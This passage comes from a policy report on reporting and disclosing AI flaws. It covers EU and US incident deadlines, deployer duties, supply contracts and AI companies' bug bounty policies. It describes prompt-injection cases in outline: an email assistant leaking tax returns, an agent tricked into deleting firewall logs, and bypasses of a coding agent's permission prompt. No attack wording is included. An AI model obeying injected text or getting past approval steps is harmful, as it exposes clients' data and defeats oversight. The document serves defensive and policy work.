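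The US has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and no general federal rule requires an AI manufacturer to report an exploited flaw in its model. Private manufacturers can choose whether to follow CISA's patching deadlines and the October practices on control incidents, report a vulnerability to CERT/CC, or request a CVE identifier. Other federal rules can require a company to report, depending on what it has lost or whether it is, for example, a listed company or a defence contractor.

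### Should governments hear within 24 hours?

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega argued for a federal duty to report AI incidents. He compared advanced AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where the US government already requires companies to report incidents. Under his proposal, a developer would prepare a safety case before release, notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident, and then work with the agency to improve the developer's security and safety procedures.

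The main argument for reporting quickly is that a government can then warn other potential victims and connect events that look unrelated to each company. For example, if OpenAI had told an agency about its models' unauthorised activity on 5 July, someone might have linked it to the intrusion at Hugging Face before OpenAI did on 20 July. This works only if the agency has staff who can interpret the reports and act on them, which was the Frontier Model Forum's concern.

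Early reports are often wrong. A company may not know within a day whether it is dealing with a prompt injection, a stolen password or an agent acting without instructions. If officials treat the first report as a finding, they may warn the wrong people. If companies fear that a mistake will count against them, their lawyers may remove anything useful. The CRA reduces this problem by asking for little at first. The form that Werry and colleagues reproduce makes the nature of the vulnerability optional at 24 hours and compulsory at 72. The early warning can be useful even if its explanation proves wrong, provided that officials treat it as provisional.

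A harder objection is that a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers. In October 2023, while the CRA was still a draft, more than 50 security specialists signed an open letter against its 24-hour rule. They feared that the reports could leak, that governments could use them for spying, and that the rule would discourage researchers from working with manufacturers. They proposed that manufacturers instead report within 72 hours after a patch or another effective mitigation became public.

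The final Act lets a CSIRT delay passing a report to its counterparts for cybersecurity reasons in exceptional cases, and it lets manufacturers mark information as sensitive. These measures give some protection, but the reports still arrive before many flaws have a fix, and they collect on one platform.

This objection is stronger for AI systems. An attacker who steals a report about an ordinary flaw can exploit it only until customers install the patch, but a prompt injection may keep working for years and across several products. Sometimes another attacker needs only the exact wording of the attack. Manufacturers should therefore leave the wording out of early reports and describe the affected product, the harm and the available mitigation. This complies with Article 14, which requires only the "general nature" of the exploit at 72 hours.

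Requiring manufacturers to report an ongoing attack within 24 hours is easier to justify than requiring them to explain in full how it works. The open letter proposed waiting for a mitigation before reporting, which would suit a flaw that one company can patch quickly but would be a poor rule for AI flaws that may never have a complete fix, or for an attack already spreading to other organisations.

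### Laws, triggers and deadlines

| Law and start date | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, Article 14: since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Actively exploited vulnerability | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available; national CSIRT and ENISA | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, apparently from 11 December 2027 |
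| The same | The same | Severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification; national CSIRT and ENISA | The same |
| AI Act, Article 73: in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure; national authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
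| AI Act, Article 55: since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Manufacturers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Code of Practice: voluntary | Manufacturers that sign it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Two, five, ten or 15 days, depending on the harm; AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None of its own; Article 55 applies |
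| SB 53: since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours; New York State | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

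## What deployers must do

When a stranger's email gets an accountancy firm's email assistant to forward a client's tax return, most of the harm falls on the firm and its client. The firm may lose the client, and it has to explain what happened, perhaps to a regulator as well. The firm is often the first to notice, because its staff know that none of them asked the assistant to send the return. But it cannot inspect the model's weights, retrain the model or see whether the same attack has hit the developer's other customers.

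The firm can still do a good deal to limit the damage from an attack, although none of it removes the flaw. It decides which accounts the assistant can reach, who approves its actions and whether to use it at all, so it can take several of the quick measures on its own. It can also keep its own records, change supplier and make sure that staff remember how to do the work by hand. EU law broadly follows the same division, requiring deployers to monitor the system, stop using it if necessary and report problems, while manufacturers have to repair it.

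### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

Most of a deployer's duties are in Article 26, which applies only to high-risk systems, such as the one that scores CVs. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a recruiter that uses the CV system must:

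- follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system as they describe
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it
- check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months
- tell applicants that the system is helping to judge them.

The recruiter must stop using the system if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the manufacturer or distributor, and the national authority, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the manufacturer, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the manufacturer, it takes over the manufacturer's duty to report under Article 73.

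The duty to suspend applies even if no harm has occurred, and Article 26 makes no express exception for a hospital whose patients rely on the system. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is rather short. Intruders had been inside some of the hijacked Ray servers for at least seven months, so a deployer that deletes its logs after six months could lose the record of how a break-in began.

These duties have not started yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same start dates as for manufacturers of high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The maximum fine will also be the same.

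### Security and data protection laws in the EU

Three other EU laws already apply, and none of them depends on whether an AI system is high-risk.

The NIS2 directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and public administration. They must report an incident if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to other people. They must send the national CSIRT or another authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within one month of that notification. Each country writes the directive into its own law, so details differ. An accountancy firm is usually outside its scope.

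Banks, insurers and other financial firms report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead. They must first decide whether an incident is "major", using criteria such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the data lost. The initial notification is due within four hours of that decision and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

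The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations of any size. The duty to report falls on the "controller", which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. For clients' tax returns, the controller is the accountancy firm, which has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The software company processes the data on the firm's behalf, so it must tell the firm about any breach it discovers.

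The GDPR is the relevant law for most small deployers. A breach under the GDPR does not require an attacker, so a firm may have to report one if its AI assistant sends one client's papers to another by mistake, or bypasses its approval step and sends them without being told to. The GDPR does not cover a case where the assistant makes up a meeting and the firm loses a client as a result.

### Reporting in the United States

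Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A US company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, and if it is, file a notice within four business days of that decision. The rules cover systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so an attack through a rented AI service can count. The notice describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

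Congress created a broader duty to report incidents in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022, but it depends on a final rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

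CISA released a more detailed reporting form in November, which other organisations can use voluntarily. It covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. None of these obviously fits a control incident, which has no attacker.

Other duties depend on the industry and location. Every US state has its own law on notifying people whose data has leaked. A cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies with different deadlines and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out.

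### One attack, several deadlines

The software company in the earlier timeline learned on the afternoon of Tuesday 6 October 2026 that an attacker was using prompt injection to steal tax returns. Suppose it warns its customers an hour later. One of them is an EU bank that uses the assistant to handle loan applications. The bank's American parent company is listed in New York.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect |
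|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 6 October, 16:00 | The bank's logs show that the assistant sent applicants' tax returns to a stranger | The GDPR's 72 hours and DORA's 24 hours begin |
| Tuesday 6 October, 18:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | DORA's four hours begin |
| Tuesday 6 October, 22:00 | The bank notifies its financial supervisor | DORA initial notification due |
| Friday 9 October, 16:00 | 72 hours have passed since the discovery | GDPR notification due |
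| Friday 9 October, 22:00 | The bank submits its intermediate report | DORA intermediate report due |
| Tuesday 13 October | The parent company decides that the incident is material | The SEC's four business days begin |
| Monday 19 October | Four business days have passed | SEC notice due |
| Monday 9 November | One month has passed since the intermediate report | DORA final report due |

The bank must also tell the applicants as soon as it can, because a stolen tax return puts them at high risk of fraud. The software company must meet its own deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act at the same time.

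Each reporting period starts with a different event: discovering the incident, classifying it, or judging that it matters to investors. The bank and its parent control the timing of the last two, which is why DORA sets an outer limit of 24 hours and the SEC forbids unreasonable delay. By Tuesday evening, the bank knows which files the assistant sent out, but probably not why. Only the software company can explain that, and its engineers are busy with the same attack at every other customer.

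In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws. It also proposed that controllers should have to report a data breach only if the risk to people is high, and should have 96 hours to do so. A single portal would save the bank some repeated data entry, but the bank would still have to work out when each reporting period starts and find the missing facts.

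### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A company that builds an AI system purely for its own use is a manufacturer under the AI Act, even if it never sells the system. Its duties are heaviest if the system is high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company using someone else's system also takes on a manufacturer's duties if it does any of the following:

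- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it when assessing whether the system met the Act's requirements, and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the manufacturer assessed.

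*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use the system to decide internal promotions, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably make the retailer a manufacturer. Its status is much less clear if it only uses the system for more kinds of job, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score requires no new code or data and uses a setting the original supplier provides, but it can still change who gets an interview.

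Customers can retrain the system and change the shortlist freely if the original manufacturer's assessment covered those changes, but they have to pay for new assessments if it covered very little. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, and all three have an interest in which changes require a new assessment, though the analysis is Schnurr's own.

A company can become a manufacturer by changing a system's purpose, even if it does no technical work on the model. For example, a company that connects a general chatbot to a tool for ranking CVs becomes the manufacturer of a high-risk system. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this also applies when staff rank the candidates themselves and use the office chatbot only to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, and warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into manufacturers.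 That would be expensive, but a summary that leaves out a qualification can harm an applicant as much as a low score. Until there is clearer guidance, an employer that wants to remain a deployer should tell staff not to use the chatbot to compare applicants, and check that they comply.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent with access to a personnel system might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task, although nobody chose to use it for recruitment. Article 25 is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose, and Schnurr finds it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

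Under the July 2026 amendments, when a deployer becomes a manufacturer, the original manufacturer must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original manufacturer clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service may not always be enough. The legal newsletter datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Commission's draft guidelines would disregard such an exclusion if the company's marketing or examples promoted high-risk uses. The original manufacturer might then count as the manufacturer of a high-risk system from the start.

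Some deployers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples. Under the Commission's guidelines, a deployer becomes the modified model's manufacturer only if this takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Deployers often don't know the original figure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, those that cannot estimate it should instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand old emails takes a tiny fraction of either amount. Even above the threshold, the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits the documentation duty to the changes and the new training data.

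Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines make anyone responsible for ensuring that modifications below the threshold comply. Perhaps nobody would even have to update the model's documentation.

The threshold also applies only to models. A small fine-tune can still be a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because that test depends on the effect of the change rather than the computing power used. A recruiter that fine-tunes its CV system on its own past decisions should check both whether it has crossed the threshold and whether it has substantially modified the system.

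### What official guidance recommends

Six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. The guidance, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, is voluntary. It advises organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. It also advises them to start agents on low-risk tasks, widen their access in stages and reduce it after failures.

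In one of the guidance's examples, an operator saves time by giving a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the trusted agent's name. In another, an agent that installs updates has permission to change any file. Someone with no right to order the deletion of firewall logs asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the logs, and the agent deletes them.

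The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that no agent be able to alter its own logs. People should decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leave that to the agent. Operators should be able to restore an agent to a version known to work well, and should test their procedures for containing a compromised agent.

Reversibility is a useful test of which actions need approval at the accountancy firm. Staff can delete a bad draft or restore a calendar entry, but they cannot take back an email with a tax return attached, so sending should require approval even if it rarely goes wrong. The advice to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is harder to follow because, taken literally, it would rule out any assistant that reads an accountant's mailbox. The guidance also contains dozens of recommendations with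 little indication of which matter most, which is not much help to a firm with one IT specialist. Permissions and approvals are the sensible place to start, since they work even when the model is fooled.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) led agencies from seven other countries in producing guidance on AI supply chains. The guidance recommends that organisations obtain and maintain an inventory of each AI system's components, including its models, data and software. It also recommends that they keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and write an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.

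A firm that keeps an inventory of the components in its AI products can check within minutes whether any of them contain a model that has reportedly been attacked. An inventory matters more for AI than for ordinary software because scanning tools often cannot identify the model inside a hosted product. But the firm can list only what its suppliers disclose, and an entry such as "large language model" is useless in an emergency because it doesn't identify which model the product contains.

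### How ready are deployers?

There is little good evidence on how many organisations follow such advice. The Australian supply chain guidance mentions one survey in which most organisations had been affected by AI-related data leaks, and other surveys in which several organisations had suffered breaches of their AI systems or poisoned training data. It gives no sample sizes or question wording for any of these surveys.

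The wording could change the result a great deal, because an "AI-related data leak" might mean an attack like EchoLeak or an employee pasting a client's letter into a public chatbot. Firms that buy security products are also more likely than other firms to answer a security company's survey. These results suggest that the problem is common but cannot show how common, and they measure harm rather than how prepared firms are.

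Questions about plans have a similar weakness. A firm may truthfully say it has an incident response plan even if the plan contains nothing about AI and nobody knows how to withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox. A more informative question is whether staff have practised withdrawing that access in the past year, and how long it took.

### What a supply contract should settle

The laws above leave many practical questions to the contract between the deployer and its supplier. The table lists the terms the accountancy firm would want to agree with the software company.

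| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Flaws and incidents | Notice within a fixed number of hours, even if no repair exists; a named contact on each side |
| Model changes | Warning before a new model version, with time to test it |
| Logs | Records of what the assistant read, wrote and did; how long the supplier keeps them; how quickly the firm can get them |
| Earlier versions | The right to return to the previous model, and how long it will remain available |
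| Help during an incident | Someone who answers at night; who may suspend the service; the price |
| Data | Whether the supplier may train models on the firm's emails |
| Liability | Which losses the supplier pays for, and up to what amount |

The deployer's contract should require the provider to report flaws even when no patch exists, because a prompt injection vulnerability may never have one. The Cyber Resilience Act sets no deadline in hours for warning users, so the contract can set one. It can also cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

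Deployers need notice of model changes, even when the changes are improvements. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetics and to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's supplier updates it, making its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems were tested with the old scores, so they may now perform worse even though they haven't changed. Their suppliers may not know about the update. Only the hospital knows how the three systems are connected, so it needs warning of every update and time to test them together.

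The right to return to an earlier model depends on the software company's own contract with the AI developer that rents it the model. The software company cannot restore a version that the developer has withdrawn. Before relying on this clause, the firm should ask how long the developer keeps old versions available.

Liability clauses often cap what a supplier pays at a year's fees. If the assistant costs the firm €6,000 a year, that cap would cover about one of the €5,000 thefts in the earlier example, but almost none of the €100 million loss from a leak of every client's records. The firm should try to negotiate a higher cap for breaches of confidentiality, or buy insurance. No clause can transfer the firm's legal duties, so if it misses the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, the data protection authority will hold it responsible, even if it can later recover some of the cost from the supplier.

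A small firm may have to accept the supplier's standard terms or go elsewhere. EU law helps some buyers. DORA requires contracts with financial firms to include help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access, and lets the AI Office publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. Neither provision covers an accountancy firm that buys an email assistant. The firm's best protection may be to ask for the terms the supplier already gives banks.

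### Who should carry more of the duty?

Some people think that deployers should carry more of the duty because they decide how a model is used. The same model is fairly harmless when it suggests email subject lines, but dangerous when it can read every client's file and send email unsupervised. The manufacturer may not know that a customer has connected the model to a tax archive. If the manufacturer had to pay for every loss, deployers would also have less reason to restrict the model's access, which often takes only a few minutes.

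Others would place more of the duty on manufacturers, since only they can repair the product. Manufacturers also see attacks on many customers and know about failures they have not published. If 5,000 small firms each spend €2,000 testing a new version of an AI assistant, they spend €10 million in total, mostly on repeating the same tests, and few have the skill to test well. The manufacturer could test the version far more thoroughly for a small part of that sum.

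Both arguments are sound, but they concern different tasks. It makes sense to give each task to whoever can do it well at the lowest cost. Manufacturers should test and repair their products, ship them with cautious settings and warn customers quickly. Deployers should limit access, supervise important actions, stop using the system when something goes wrong and report the harm.

A deployer can do its part only if the manufacturer has done its own. An accountant cannot supervise an AI assistant that has no approval step, and the firm cannot investigate an incident without logs. The manufacturer's duties should therefore come first, and a deployer should not be blamed for failing to use a control that the product lacked. A deployer bears more responsibility if it was given a clear warning and a working control and ignored them. So does a large bank, which can test products itself, insist on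 better terms and refuse to buy a system that it cannot supervise.

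## Policies for receiving and disclosing vulnerability reports

Manufacturers often first learn of a flaw from outsiders, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public document in which a company tells researchers where to send a report, which flaws it wants to hear about, when it will reply, whether it might sue, what it pays and when they may publish. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of the products it covers to have such a policy.

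### What a policy has to settle

Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than one channel for reports. Anthropic has merged its former reporting programme into its bug bounty, which runs on HackerOne and covers flaws in code and infrastructure. Jailbreaks go to a separate email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a form for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, if they draw out information about biological threats. OpenAI (2026) runs one bounty for security and, since March, another for safety. Its staff can move reports between them, which helps because a researcher who sees an assistant leak a file may not know whether the model was manipulated or the permissions were wrong.

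AI companies' policies differ most in scope. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It also excludes cases where a user has set Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to edit files without asking, and other software on the machine then runs those files. Anthropic holds the user who chose the setting responsible, much as Anyscale did with Ray. OpenAI's safety bounty also excludes jailbreaks, but it pays for prompt injections in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent.

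Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives reasons for excluding jailbreaks from the bug bounty program. They usually affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which a company must do if it pays only the first reporter. Microsoft explains more than most companies, and a researcher can use its descriptions of AI attacks and its severity ratings to work out in advance how it will probably rate a report.

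Anthropic and OpenAI aim to acknowledge a report within three business days, but neither gives a date for a fix. Anthropic says it will address, mitigate or remediate a confirmed vulnerability "to the extent feasible". That qualifier is realistic for flaws in models, but it gives the researcher nothing to hold the company to. A company that cannot promise a fix could still promise to decide by a set date whether it accepts the report and what it will do in the meantime.

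Companies offer researchers legal protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow their rules. Researchers need this protection because testing can look exactly like an attack and may break the law even when the tester means well. Anthropic's conditions include taking no more data than is needed to prove the flaw, staying out of other people's accounts and making no threats. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tests the email assistant may have the software company's permission but not the AI developer's, and neither company's promise binds a public prosecutor.

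Safe harbours do not always clearly cover model testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists adversarial testing of models among its exclusions, so it is unclear whether its safe harbour protects someone who tests jailbreaks, although Anthropic welcomes reports of them. OpenAI's bounty rules as of July 2024 were clearer, ruling out rewards for jailbreaks but extending the safe harbour to research on them.

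Rewards show what a company most wants to hear about. OpenAI's security bounty pays up to $100,000, according to the technology news site DIGIT. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward in Google's AI bounty is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safety test. Anthropic may pay only $100 for a flaw that a third party has to fix. The low reward is understandable because the flaw is in somebody else's product, but it gives researchers little reason to trace a problem to a shared component.

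Finally, the policy should state when the researcher may publish. OpenAI asks for secrecy until there is a fix or "sufficient mitigation", and then agrees a timetable. Its 2024 bounty rules also set a target of authorising publication within 90 days of receiving the report. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and sets itself no deadline for giving it. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Google supports researchers who publish the details after seven days without a patch or an advisory. It accepts that a week may be too short for a patch, but considers it long enough to tell users to switch a service off or restrict access to it.

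### What 264 companies' policies contain

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) provide the best evidence on the wider industry in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner and searched for each company's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which list a website's security contacts. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% offered bounties, 16% had a policy without rewards, and the remaining 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address or form.

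Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, which is 18% of the whole sample and 29% of the 168 companies with any reporting channel. Model developers did best, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among data science platforms, 68% had no channel, though outsiders may also find those products harder to reach. Piao and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 USENIX Security conference has the same main figures.

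The shares for each kind of flaw need more careful interpretation because each has a different, very small denominator. For each kind, Piao and colleagues counted only the policies that placed it in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
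| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection is therefore 10 of 14 mentions. Those ten mentions come from at most ten companies, or under 4% of the sample, so the figure does not show that most AI companies accept such reports. If one more policy accepted reports of hallucinations, the figure for hallucinations would rise from 14% to 25%.

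The paper also contains some inconsistencies. Its introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, which is one in six rather than one in seven. It classes 46 companies as clarifying their position on AI flaws and seven as refusing them outright, which adds up to 53, not 48. It dates the first policy to accept prompt injection, from the software company Asana, to two different months in 2020, although the term came into use only in 2022. These problems do not affect the main findings, but the early dates in the paper's history of policies need checking.

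In the table, flaws described by their effect on a system, such as access to another customer's data, were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). Flaws named after a technique or an unwanted output were in scope much less often. Companies that excluded a flaw usually said that the model was behaving as expected or that nobody had shown a security impact. Five cited results that they could not reproduce, and two said they had no way to patch the problem. A researcher who has hijacked the email assistant would therefore do well to title the report "a stranger can read a client's mail" and mention prompt injection in the second line.

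Two thirds of the 48 policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, compared with 18% of the 120 policies that did not mention AI. Together, that is about 54 companies, or roughly one AI company in five. Among the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

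A written policy is weak evidence of whether a company replies in three days, pays fairly or repairs anything. The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had a channel for reports but had not updated their policies for AI. One of them, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had nonetheless patched a prompt injection that let attackers run commands. By contrast, Piao and colleagues recall that when an earlier team reported a hidden-text attack to several makers of commercial language software, it got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time. Ten of the bounty programmes in the study were private, so outsiders could not read even their rules.

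Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues tracked them until August 2025, when OpenAI was one of eight companies that accepted AI reports only through a separate channel without rewards. OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty. To study how companies handle reports in practice, researchers would need dated records of reports, replies and fixes, which the companies and the bounty platforms hold.

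### Where the usual procedure strains

A publication deadline pressures a company that could fix a flaw but has delayed doing so. It does little when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, as with many of the weaknesses that Lohn and Hoffman called inherent. After 90 days the researcher can either stay silent indefinitely or publish an attack that still works. OpenAI's phrase "sufficient mitigation" allows another option, because the software company can withdraw the sending tool long before anyone makes the model reliable. But OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and a researcher who disagrees has no deadline to rely on.

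Claude Code normally asks the user's permission before it runs a command, and researchers have found various ways around this request. In its bounty policy, Anthropic says it is preparing one broad repair for all of them and will probably close new reports as duplicates if the repair will cover them. A broad repair is better engineering than a series of small ones, but researchers whose reports are closed get no reward and are asked to stay silent with no end date. Anthropic could easily give a target date for the repair.

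The procedure also becomes unwieldy when one flaw affects many companies. Anthropic asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each of them. For a jailbreak that works on products from a dozen companies, the researcher must look for a reporting channel at each company and accept its rules. If Piao and colleagues' sample is representative, about four of the companies will have no channel. The first company to let the researcher publish effectively decides when the flaw becomes public for all of them. CERT/CC can coordinate in such cases, as it does for ordinary software.

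Reporting a flaw takes an extra step when a product runs on another company's AI model. Someone who finds a weakness in an email assistant will naturally report it to the company that sells the assistant, but only the AI developer can retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies which build on other people's models either forward such reports or name the AI services they use, so that researchers know whom to contact. Naming the services is less work for the company, but it leaves an unpaid outsider to pursue the report with the developer.

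Results that do not reproduce reliably are a problem for both reporters and developers. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. Engineers need a rule like this because they cannot test a fix against an attack they never see succeed. But in ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of meeting the threshold, and one with a rate of 60% has a 17% chance of missing it. The rule also excludes an email attack that works 2% of the time, even though an attacker who sends it 100 times is very likely to succeed at least once. Under a fairer rule, reporters would state the number of trials and successes and the model version, and developers would consider how easily an attacker could repeat the attempt.

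Finally, publication may help attackers until the flaw is fixed. For biological jailbreaks, companies have chosen secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* places every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also requires participants to sign one. This secrecy is easy to defend because members of the public cannot protect themselves against a stranger's use of a jailbreak, so publishing its exact wording would help almost only people who want to misuse it.

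Deployers can act on a warning about prompt injection by withdrawing a tool or requiring approval. They need to know which product has the flaw, what an attacker can do with it and how to limit the damage, but they don't need the text of the attack. A company could publish this information within days and withhold the attack text. Under non-disclosure agreements, outsiders cannot check whether the company fixed the flaws they found, and a rival whose model shares the weakness may never hear of it. Agreements that let researchers tell other affected developers would solve the second problem.

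### A separate process for AI flaws?

Several groups of researchers think these difficulties call for a new system. Cattell and colleagues' scheme, which includes model cards and an independent appeals panel, would cover bias and inaccuracy as well as security. Bieringer and colleagues argue for a separate way of describing AI security incidents, because the existing forms for ordinary security and for AI safety each leave out part of what happened. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects.

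One argument for broader programmes is that current policies miss much of the harm people complain about. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories and reports from the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of them. The database captures visible failures more often than less visible break-ins, so the true gap is probably smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

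Others would extend the existing channels. A leak of customers' data is equally serious whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model, and security teams already know how to receive, rank and track such reports. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the two best-known bug bounty platforms, have added AI categories to their reporting forms. A second system would also require researchers to classify a flaw before they understand it, and companies could send reports there to avoid paying rewards.

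Google's experience suggests a compromise between separating abuse reports from security reports and handling them together. It set up a separate bounty for abuse, meaning harmful uses of features that work as designed. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that such risks are "often inherent to product features", so the remedy is usually a safeguard against large-scale misuse rather than removal of the feature. When Google later started its AI bounty, it had one panel judge both kinds of report and pay whichever reward was higher, so researchers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong category.

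A single reporting channel that sends each report to the right specialists seems best for most companies. Security engineers can handle a leaked file, and people who understand discrimination law can handle a biased ranking. The proposed appeals panel and the proposed way to pass one report to many manufacturers would add the most. No company can carry out either proposal alone, but neither requires a separate process for AI.

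### Do secrecy periods still make sense?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw stays reasonably secret while the manufacturer works on it. In 2026, open-source maintainers began to dispute that assumption, because AI tools now let many people search the same public code and find the same bug.

The argument for short secrecy periods, or none, is that if attackers can run the same tools as reporters, secrecy hides the flaw mainly from users, who could otherwise block access to the affected program. Secrecy also prevents other volunteers from helping with the repair. Because reporters cannot see that a bug is already known, maintainers have to answer repeated private reports of it.

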